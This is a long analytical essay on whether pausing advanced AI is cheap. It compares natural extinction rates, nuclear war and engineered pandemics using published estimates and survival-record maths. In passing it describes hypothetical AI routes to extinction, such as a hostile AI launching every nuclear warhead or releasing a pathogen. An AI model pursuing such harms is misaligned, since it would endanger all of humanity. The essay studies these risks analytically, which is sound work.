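# Natural extinction risk and the cost of pausing AI

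## The claim that waiting is cheap

Natural events such as a large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption, or the explosion of a nearby star could cause human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that natural causes destroy humanity or its prospects at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use figures like this to argue that humanity can wait to build the most powerful AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe, because nature is so unlikely to cause extinction in the meantime.

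An AI pause is an enforced halt or limit on developing AI systems more capable than a set level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Proposals of both kinds exist. According to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Nobel laureates signed a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field, until experts agree that developers can build it safely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that another group recommends a "verified slowdown" between the major powers that would spread the approach to superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". A ban that ends only when experts agree could last for years or centuries, so its supporters especially need to know what would be lost with each year of waiting.

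Written out, the comforting argument has three steps:

1. Natural extinction risk is tiny, about one in a million per year.
2. So the world is safe enough to wait in.
3. So delaying advanced AI costs little.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only with a further premise, usually unstated, that natural risk is nearly all the risk there is apart from AI. Someone could accept every published figure about asteroids and still think the next fifty years without advanced AI would be dangerous, because of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. "Cost" in step 3 also means only added danger to humanity as a whole. Delay could also harm people who die of a disease that AI might have cured, and extinction figures don't include those deaths.

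### Risk per century and risk per year

Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction that includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, Ord gave two examples that leave people alive: a collapse so deep that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and permanently enslaves its people. So a person can think nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors and still count it as a serious existential risk.

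Natural risk comes from causes that humanity did not create, unlike anthropogenic risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which come from human activity. The natural background rate is the yearly probability that humanity dies out from natural causes alone.

That rate is one example of a hazard rate: the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant *h*, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h* and through a hundred years with probability (1 − *h*)^100. The risk per century, *P*, is whatever remains:

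P = 1 − (1 − h)^100

Solving for the yearly figure gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

Dividing a small risk per century by 100 gives almost exactly the risk per year. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century is about one in a million per year, or 0.0001%. For large risks, division gives too low an answer. A 50% risk per century is 0.69% per year, but dividing by 100 gives 0.5%.

The formula assumes that the hazard stays constant, which is a reasonable simplification for asteroids but a poor one for a technology that people are still inventing. For such a technology, an estimate of the risk over a century is of little use for estimating the risk over the next ten years.

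### The risks that the natural rate leaves out

Anders Sandberg (2014), then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the one-in-a-million figure in answer to a question about the greatest threat to humanity. He based it on the few million years that a typical mammal species lasts, and used it to argue that "Natural risks are far smaller than human-caused risks." The Cuban Missile Crisis meant there had been at least one close call in 69 years of nuclear weapons, which suggested to him a risk many times higher than one in a million per year. The comparison is loose, since a close call is not a war and a war might not kill everyone. But even if only one such close call in a thousand led to extinction, the nuclear risk would still exceed the natural one.

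Ord gives the same history. He told Fitch that humanity faced mainly natural risks for about two hundred thousand years, and that the risks it posed to itself rose above that background only with the atomic bomb. He expects new human-made risks to appear at an increasing rate. He would like humanity to spend centuries on the Long Reflection, an unhurried public discussion of what to do with its future, but only after it has reached "existential security", when it has escaped the present dangers and built lasting protection against new ones. The comforting argument assumes that humanity already has that kind of time.

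### Who argues this way

No prominent advocate of a pause appears to have argued in print that waiting adds little risk simply because natural extinction risk is low. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) comes closest, but its version is conditional. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. A year of delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. So "if the only source of existential risk other than AI were natural risks", a year of waiting would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as it added. This result depends on that assumption, which the paper later drops to count human-made risks as well.

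A commenter under *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument on different grounds. The commenter writes that the risk of literal extinction from anything other than advanced AI "seems vanishingly small for the foreseeable future", and concludes that the world should work towards a pause of many decades, provided that people use the time to work vigorously on alignment.

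This is a better argument than the bare inference, because the commenter has looked at the human-made dangers and judged them small. That judgement depends on a forecast that biotechnology able to kill everyone is many decades off without AI's help, and on counting only "literal" extinction. The commenter grants that several catastrophes have a moderate probability over decades, and that some could disrupt civilisation for millennia. If even a modest share of those disruptions proved permanent, the existential risk of waiting would no longer be vanishingly small, although the extinction risk might be.

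The best-known advocates of a long halt do not need to assume a low natural extinction rate. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the choice as one between rushing ahead "and killing everyone" and "taking the time to do the job properly". For someone nearly certain that superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, waiting is the better choice even in a fairly dangerous world. Some opponents of haste also express a general contentment with the present, though this is more a mood than an argument from the natural rate. For example, the chapter list of Liron Shapira's interview with the psychologist Geoffrey Miller includes the headings "What's the hurry?" and "Humanity is doing incredibly well".

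The careful version of the claim, which is the one worth testing, is that the risk from everything other than AI, including human-made risk, is small compared with the risk from AI. Pointing out that nuclear weapons exist does not refute it, since its defenders know this and still think, based on the numbers, that waiting is better.

### State risk and transition risk

Delay affects different dangers in different ways, and the usual terms for this come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. Asteroid impact is the clearest example. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry notes that, without a way to deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. A transition risk, which is Ord's term in *The Precipice* for what Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a change. The standard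 example is building the first superintelligence. The danger comes during or just after the change, so it does not build up over the years a society waits before making it.

A year of delay therefore adds a year's worth of every state risk. It may also reduce the transition risk from AI, if people spend the year learning how to build it safely. The EA Forum entry finds no general presumption for or against postponing a transition, because the effect depends on what happens in the meantime. If alignment research stalls during that year while computer chips get cheaper, more groups, including less careful ones, will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, and the transition could be more dangerous than it would have been without the delay.

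State risks are often natural and transition risks are often technological, but nuclear war is a state risk that people created. Its danger accumulates year by year, like the danger from asteroids. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats them as a transition risk that arrives with the technology. But if synthetic biology ever lets a small group make a pathogen that could end civilisation, that ability will persist, and humanity will then face a continuing state risk, possibly a large one.

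Putting Ord's estimates, as that paper lists them, into the formula above shows how much this matters. He puts the risk this century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. The table treats the risks as independent and the hazard as constant.

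| Risks that continue during a pause | Per century | Per year | Over a 10-year pause | Over a 1,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Also nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.3% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Also engineered pandemics and other human-made risks | 9% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 60% |

The 2022 paper suggested that, if state risks were all that mattered, humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without much harm. The paper's author had the middle row in mind, but withdraws the suggestion given the bottom row, and thinks a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise. No one should take the 60% literally, because nobody can say that a hazard will stay constant for a thousand years. The ten-year figure in the bottom row is also shaky, and probably too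 high for a pause that starts now, because Ord expects much of the technological risk to come later in the century. All of these inputs are one philosopher's considered judgements, not measured frequencies.

Still, the yearly figure in the bottom row is about nine hundred times the natural rate. If Ord is roughly right, an estimate of the risk of waiting based only on the natural rate is too low by that factor.

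Although the argument is bad, a pause of some years would still be worth its risk on these numbers. The guess is that a year of alignment research removes a full percentage point of AI risk, which is about eleven times the 0.09% risk of waiting. But that ratio has fallen from ten thousand to eleven, so the conclusion now depends heavily on the guess about research. If the yearly gain dropped below 0.09 percentage points, say because researchers had already solved the easier problems, another year of waiting would raise the total risk.

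### What would settle it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the picture of a choice "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. On any given day the disease is unlikely to kill, but the days add up, and the operation could kill at once. Bostrom's own conclusion, that fairly early development is often best, leans on the interests of people now alive, who will die of old age if nothing changes. The comparison is useful without that conclusion. A sensible patient would ask how fast the disease is advancing, whether the operation would cure it, and whether a better surgeon is likely to come along soon. For AI the corresponding questions are these:

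1. How large are the risks that continue while AI waits, with the human-made ones included?
2. Would advanced AI reduce those risks? A danger that would persist just as strongly after a successful launch is no reason to hurry.
3. How fast does waiting make AI safer?

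## What the natural extinction rate measures

Nobody can estimate the rate of human extinction by counting past cases, since there are none. An alternative is to list the natural hazards, estimate how often each would kill everyone, and add up the results, but the list may be incomplete. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and worked out only in 1980 that they could cause mass extinctions. A careful list made in 1950 would therefore have left out asteroids, now the most famous hazard on it.

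*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the total risk from all natural causes, known and unknown, without listing them. It uses the fact that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the risk were high. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Unless humanity has been extremely lucky, the risk is well below 1% per century.

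### The survival formula

If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for T years is

P(survive T years) = e^(−μT)

For small rates this gives the same answer as multiplying (1 − h) by itself once for every year. With T at 200,000 years, two rates matter most:

- At 1 in 14,000 per year, μT is about 14.3, and e^(−14.3) is about 0.0000006. Survival would have been less likely than one in a million.
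- At 1 in 87,000 per year, μT is about 2.3, and e^(−2.3) is about 0.10. Survival would have been about 10% likely.

The true rate is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. To get a bound from any other record, choose a survival probability p that seems too low to believe, and solve for the rate:

μ = ln(1/p) / T

A survival record ten times as long gives an upper bound on the extinction rate that is ten times lower. The much-quoted figure of 1 in 870,000 comes from the record of the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old and includes earlier human species such as *Homo erectus*.

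| Record of survival | Length in years | Yearly rate that makes survival 10% likely | Yearly rate that makes survival one-in-a-million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
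| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bottom row relies on the most assumptions. Most species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, although the lineage survived. Readers who doubt that *Homo erectus* faced roughly the same risks as *Homo sapiens* can use the top row instead.

All of these figures are upper bounds. If the true rate were one in a hundred million, the fossils would look the same, and a younger species facing identical dangers would get a higher bound only because it was younger. The 10% in the table is the probability of surviving this long if the rate were that high, not the probability that the rate is that high. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone who started out strongly convinced of a high rate could still believe in one after seeing the evidence. This would take a very strong prior conviction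 for the one-in-a-million column, but only a fairly ordinary one for the 10% column.

### Survivorship bias

If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to calculate the extinction rate. Anyone who asks how long their species has lasted will find that it has survived until now, whether the risk was high or low. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this worry about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If they are right, we might learn very little about the risk from a long record of survival.

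Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test for the bias by adding a second event to their model, the point at which humans become able to study their own past, which might require language, writing or science. They then calculate how likely a 200,000-year record is, given that such observers exist. In the simplest version, observers have the same chance of arising every year. Even if that chance is so low that the expected wait is billions of years, the one-in-a-million bound moves only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The 10% bound moves from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

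The shift is small because, if the extinction rate were high, most species that survived long enough to produce scientists would still have short records. Suppose human species typically died out after 1,000 years. A few might still produce scientists, but nearly all of those would do so unusually early, and their scientists would look back on a record of about 1,000 years. Even among species that produced scientists, a record of 200,000 years would be extremely rare.

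The bound becomes much weaker in one case. If it always takes exactly 195,000 years to produce a scientist, then every scientist finds a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years carry any information. The 10% bound would then rise to about 1 in 2,200 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because almost every biological and cultural process involves some chance. They also cite archaeological evidence that such developments don't follow a fixed timetable. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

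Thomas thinks that no correction is needed in the first place. He imagines a Martian, in no danger herself, who studies the Earth and learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years and have taken up science. She would treat their long survival as evidence of a low extinction rate. A human scientist knows all the same facts, and learning "I am the human" rather than "I am the Martian" adds nothing about the rate. On his diagnosis, the 2019 model takes it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and so throws away what that survival reveals. If S is the time observers take to arise, the full evidence is that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and that S fell within them. The probability of this is

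P(S ≤ 200,000, given survival) × e^(−200,000μ)

The first factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels out of any comparison between extinction rates. This leaves the original formula, which holds even if observers take a fixed time to arise.

Thomas's argument relies on views about how to reason from one's own existence that philosophers still dispute, as he acknowledges. The bounds stand if he is right, and even if he is wrong they are roughly correct unless science really does develop on a fixed schedule.

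### Other species and known hazards

Data on other species largely avoid the problem, because people would still be here to collect them even if most other mammals had died out quickly. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a single species. Other estimates are lower, some far lower. All are well below 1 in 87,000, but the highest is slightly above 1 in 870,000. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the tightest bound, though humans are more widespread and numerous than a typical mammal and eat a more varied diet.

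Other hominins, the extinct close relatives of humans, died out somewhat faster than mammals in general. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. The median for a hominin species, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, is about 970,000 years. The implied extinction rate is also consistent with the bounds from the 200,000-year record. Our own ancestors probably drove some of these species extinct, so the purely natural rate may have been lower.

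Finally, the paper checks whether any known hazard occurs too often for the bound to be right. If an event that would kill everyone happened every 10,000 years, the bound would have to be wrong. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and dangerously close supernovae occur about once every 100 million. Flood basalts, huge lava eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions, occur about once every 32 million years. By a generous count, there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million.

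One estimate puts supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, which would mean about a dozen since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Most eruptions of this size plainly do not cause human extinction. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

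### Ord's estimate

Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century is a best guess at the natural risk rather than an upper bound, and nearly all of it comes from supervolcanoes. In the table from *The Precipice* that he discusses with Wiblin and colleagues, he puts the risk from supervolcanic eruptions at 1 in 10,000, from asteroids and comets at one in a million, and from stellar explosions at one in a billion. He puts the chance of a supereruption this century at about 1 in 200, so his estimates imply that about one in fifty such eruptions would destroy humanity's prospects, a fraction for which there is little evidence.

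The 200,000-year record alone gives an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, or 1 in 870 per century, which is more than ten times Ord's estimate. The genus record gives a bound of about 1 in 8,700 per century, just above his estimate. The familiar "one in a million per year" therefore depends on the longer record, or on what scientists know about particular hazards.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the book, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such numbers, though it accepts that the evidence on asteroids is better than most. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.0043% for extinction from non-human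 causes by 2100. Per year, that is a little over half of Ord's rate. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, whereas Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

These disagreements hardly matter for deciding about a pause. Even if the natural rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, the highest rate plausibly consistent with the record, a ten-year pause would add only a 0.07% risk of natural extinction, so the first step of the comforting argument holds up well.

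### Why the record says so little about nuclear weapons

The method works when the record is long and the danger has stayed constant or declined. Neither is true of dangers that people have invented. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and putting that into the same formula gives

μ = 2.3 / 80 ≈ 0.029

Eighty years without a nuclear extinction gives an upper bound of about 1 in 35 per year on the risk, using the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks. At that rate, the chance of extinction over a century would be 94%. The stricter one-in-a-million standard gives a bound of about 1 in 6 per year. The eighty-year record is therefore compatible with almost any view about nuclear weapons, including the view that they will very probably kill everyone by the early 2100s.

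The bound for nuclear weapons, 1 in 35, is 2,500 times weaker than the natural one only because the record is 2,500 times shorter. It doesn't show that nuclear weapons are that dangerous. The formula gives the same bound for extinction by microwave oven, because the microwave oven is about as old as the atomic bomb. Evidence about nuclear risk has to come from somewhere else, such as the history of near misses or research on what a war would do to the climate. For a pathogen designed to kill everyone, the formula gives no bound, because as far as anyone knows nobody has ever been able to make one, so T is zero.

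The 2019 paper states this limit explicitly: "No similar guarantee can be made for risks that our ancestors did not face". Ord (2015) had already made the same point in the abstract of a talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?* He says that it is very difficult to put either an upper or a lower bound on human-made extinction risk, though he argues that it is at least ten times the natural risk.

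The 2019 paper uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to make an argument like Sandberg's, but with numbers. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only illustrative, and 1962 was an unusually bad year, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

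### Baum's objection

In 2023 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, objected that even the natural part of the calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because the way people live has changed over the past 200,000 years even if the hazards may not have changed much. A solar storm disrupted telegraph systems in 1859. Storms of that size come perhaps once every 100 to 500 years, so early humans lived through hundreds of them and presumably never noticed. Their survival is no evidence of how a society that runs on electricity would cope. Baum also worries that a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and set off a real one, and that a disease that would once have died out with an isolated band of foragers can now spread around the world by plane.

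He also thinks the focus on extinction is too narrow. If civilisation collapsed and never recovered, the long-run loss might be comparable, and industrial civilisation has lasted only about 200 years, compared with humanity's 200,000. Under the survival formula, that shorter record puts the upper bound on the yearly chance of a natural disaster causing its collapse at 1 in 87, which is a thousand times weaker than the bound on extinction.

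This objection to the extinction figure has limited force. To kill everyone, an eruption or an asteroid would have to kill the subsistence farmers, herders and remote islanders who depend least on the systems that would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that collapse does not imply extinction, since people are widely dispersed and rely on infrastructure to very different degrees. Early humans survived the same hazards with stone tools, and for about 130,000 of the 200,000 years they lived only in Africa. Most city dwellers would do much worse than a Stone Age forager if food stopped arriving, but extinction requires that nobody survives, and billions of people now live on several continents, with many more kinds of crops. Baum's own example of a population more vulnerable than its ancestors is a hypothetical future one in which nobody farms for subsistence.

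Ord accepts that disease is an exception. He does not count even naturally arising pandemics as natural risks, because travel and closer contact between populations may have made them more dangerous, though medicine reduces the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to carry an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 per year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound. An asteroid mistaken for a missile is another exception, but nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths, so the risk belongs with the human-made ones.

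Baum is right about collapse, and this affects Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is meant to include collapses that humanity never recovers from. Ord grants that the argument from the record works best for extinction. How far the estimate should rise depends on how often natural shocks would destroy civilisation and how often the survivors would fail to rebuild it. Baum does not estimate either rate, and researchers disagree about the second. Bostrom and Ord expect recovery in most cases, while Baum and his colleagues are less hopeful.

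Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.05% chance that, at some point before 2100, a non-human cause other than disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. On the very pessimistic assumption that every such disaster would end civilisation for good, the natural risk would be about six in a million per year. That is several times Ord's figure, but less than a hundredth of the 0.09% per year that his estimates imply once engineered pandemics and the other human-made dangers are included.

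## Nuclear war and engineered pandemics during a pause

Nuclear war accounts for about a ninetieth of the 0.09% annual risk implied by Ord's estimates, and engineered pandemics account for more than a third. Most of the rest comes from two catch-all categories, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks. Some forecasters put the risk from engineered pandemics hundreds of times lower than Ord does, which makes the total uncertain too.

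Each part is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction, given the event)

Someone can expect a nuclear war this century and still think extinction very unlikely. Two people can agree about how often pandemics will start, yet give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred for the chance that one could kill everyone. Both the chance of a disaster and the chance that it kills everyone matter for a pause, because a disaster that leaves billions of people alive could still end the pause.

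### The chance of a nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% per year over roughly twenty years. The median participant spent nine hours on the project and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

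A median forecast can hide wide disagreement. In March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the highest estimate was 0.02% and the lowest was about four million times smaller.

The estimates vary partly because nobody knows which past events to count. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters appeared in the last section, asked about nuclear catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters took the historical rate of such events to be zero. Others started from hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave them one or two cases in 77 years. One team found that this choice could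 change the forecast by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about near misses like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They had to decide which incidents counted and how close each had come to war, and governments may still be keeping some incidents secret.

Past surveys offer little help in choosing. The median estimate among 79 security experts surveyed in 2005 was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but even if that estimate was correct, there was an 80% chance of no attack.

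In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%. The superforecasters' figures are hard to reconcile with the later survey. They gave a 0.5% chance by 2030, or about 0.06% per year, of a catastrophe that would kill some 800 million people. Two years later, a panel of superforecasters gave 0.05% per year for an event that kills at least 10 million. The second figure should be larger, because any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. The panels were different, and the tournament ended in October 2022, when fear of Russian nuclear use was high. Even so, the mismatch suggests that any of these estimates could be off by a factor of several or more.

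The state of arms control in 2026 is a reason to lean towards the higher figures. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. That total includes retired weapons waiting for dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 usable warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

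New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Al Majalla's *New START expiry points to a reemphasis on nuclear deterrence* notes that the two countries lost verification and transparency as well as numerical caps. Kristensen told DW that nuclear-armed states were "even walking away from" their disarmament commitments. The 2024 survey predates the treaty's expiry, but its more worried participants had already mentioned the weakening of arms control, so their forecasts may partly account for it.

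Nuclear risk also depends on events that could happen within a few years. Williams and colleagues found that the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave such fighting only a 5% chance.

Governments could also lower nuclear risk without help from AI. The median expert thought that six policies together would halve it. These include a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews of how weapons might go off by mistake. But experts gave each of those two only a 15% chance of adoption, so supporters of a long pause cannot assume that this reduction will happen.

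### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear bombs themselves could not reach everyone. His team looked for ways a hostile AI could cause human extinction, including by launching every warhead in the world. They concluded that some people would probably survive such an attack, because humans are too numerous and widely spread, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A few thousand survivors could in principle rebuild the species.

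Famine would kill far more people than the explosions. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so harvests fail around the world. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on extinction risks, describes a dispute between two groups of climate modellers over how bad this would be. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the fires would make less soot and spread it less widely, and so damage the climate less.

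No one can test these models directly. Their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season, and on whether smoke from cities behaves like material from volcanic eruptions. Tournament forecasters disagreed sharply about how far to trust the models. Some noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, though they could not tell whether the research had led to the campaigning or the reverse.

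The dispute matters less for extinction risk than it seems to. If 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would still be alive. Most of the targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere, and even a severe nuclear winter would leave some people with food on islands, on coasts or in the far south. Something else would have to go wrong to kill all the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

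The tournament's forecasts fit this view. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast shows roughly how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The superforecasters gave a 0.074% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2100, a ratio of about one in 54. The thirteen nuclear experts gave 0.55% and 8%, or about one in 15. The experts thought catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have differed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

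For the period to 2030, the same division gives much lower fractions, one in 500 for superforecasters and one in 50 for the experts. Perhaps both groups expected arsenals to grow or new weapons to appear, or perhaps people are bad at handling very small probabilities. Taken at face value, these fractions mean that a nuclear war during a short pause beginning now would be less likely to cause extinction than one late in the century.

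### The chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic

It would also be hard for a disease to kill everyone. It would have to reach remote communities, kill people with rare genetic resistance, and spread faster than vaccines and treatments could stop it. Natural pathogens that kill their hosts quickly also tend to spread less well. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. His team still found pandemics a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war. They thought the main obstacle to extinction would be that some communities would isolate themselves.

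Some historical evidence supports the pessimists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that diseases brought by Europeans helped wipe out 98% of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, and that disease has driven at least one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island, to extinction. No known disease has all the traits needed to threaten humanity, but they worry that biotechnology could combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart.

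Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, or about 0.034% per year. Researchers often present Millett and Snyder-Beattie as sceptics by comparison, and two of the three estimates in their paper are far lower than his.

One paper starts from the risk that laboratory research on dangerous flu viruses causes a global pandemic. An earlier assessment put the chance of an accident in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1% per year. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that three quarters of the work happens elsewhere, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% per year. It then assumes that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation, which puts the annual risk of such a catastrophe at between about 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million. The paper describes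 the 1 in 10,000 figure as somewhat arbitrary.

Another estimate assumes that violence follows a power law, a pattern found in historical data in which attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. For chemical and biological terrorism, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Extended far beyond any real attack, the pattern implies that about 1 in 70,000 attacks, or (5 billion)^−0.5, would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack per year and a tenth of such disasters lead to extinction, the extinction risk is about 1 in 700,000 per year. The same method applied to wars gives about 1 in 2 million.

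Ord's figure is about 240 times the highest of these results and about 20,000 times the lowest. The paper's remaining estimate comes from a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or about 0.02% per year, which is not far from Ord's figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard the survey as subjective and unreliable, but they also warn that their two historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, that biotechnology may become cheap and easy to use. Because the models extrapolate from the past and Ord expects this century to differ from it, the low numbers are better evidence about the next few years than about 2090.

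The tournament found a similar split. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. Biology experts gave 3% for the catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The groups differed about fourfold on catastrophe and a hundredfold on extinction. The superforecasters seem to have thought that about one in 80 of these catastrophes would kill everyone, and the experts about one in three.

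The evidence for the one-in-three estimate is thin. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, and most of the original fourteen had been graduate students or policy researchers. The organisers barred discussion of these questions in case it gave someone dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer. The estimate also fits poorly with the experts' other forecasts, which included a median of zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050.

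Williams offers two explanations. The experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or they may have had in mind routes the survey did not ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, part of their 1% is AI risk, and an AI pause would reduce it.

### Why biological risk may not stay constant

An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth because astronomers have published more papers. Biological risk is different, because it depends on what people know how to do. A simple way to write the yearly hazard is

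h = N × a × s

where N is the number of people or groups able to make a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone, *a* is the yearly chance that one of them releases it, on purpose or by accident, and *s* is the chance that the release then succeeds in spite of every defence.

Some people have wanted to do this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons, and a few radical environmental groups have called for human extinction. So far people with that aim have lacked the ability, so N among them has been zero or close to it. N grows as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn the methods, and it rarely shrinks, because people don't forget published science. Even if *a* stays tiny, the hazard rises with N.

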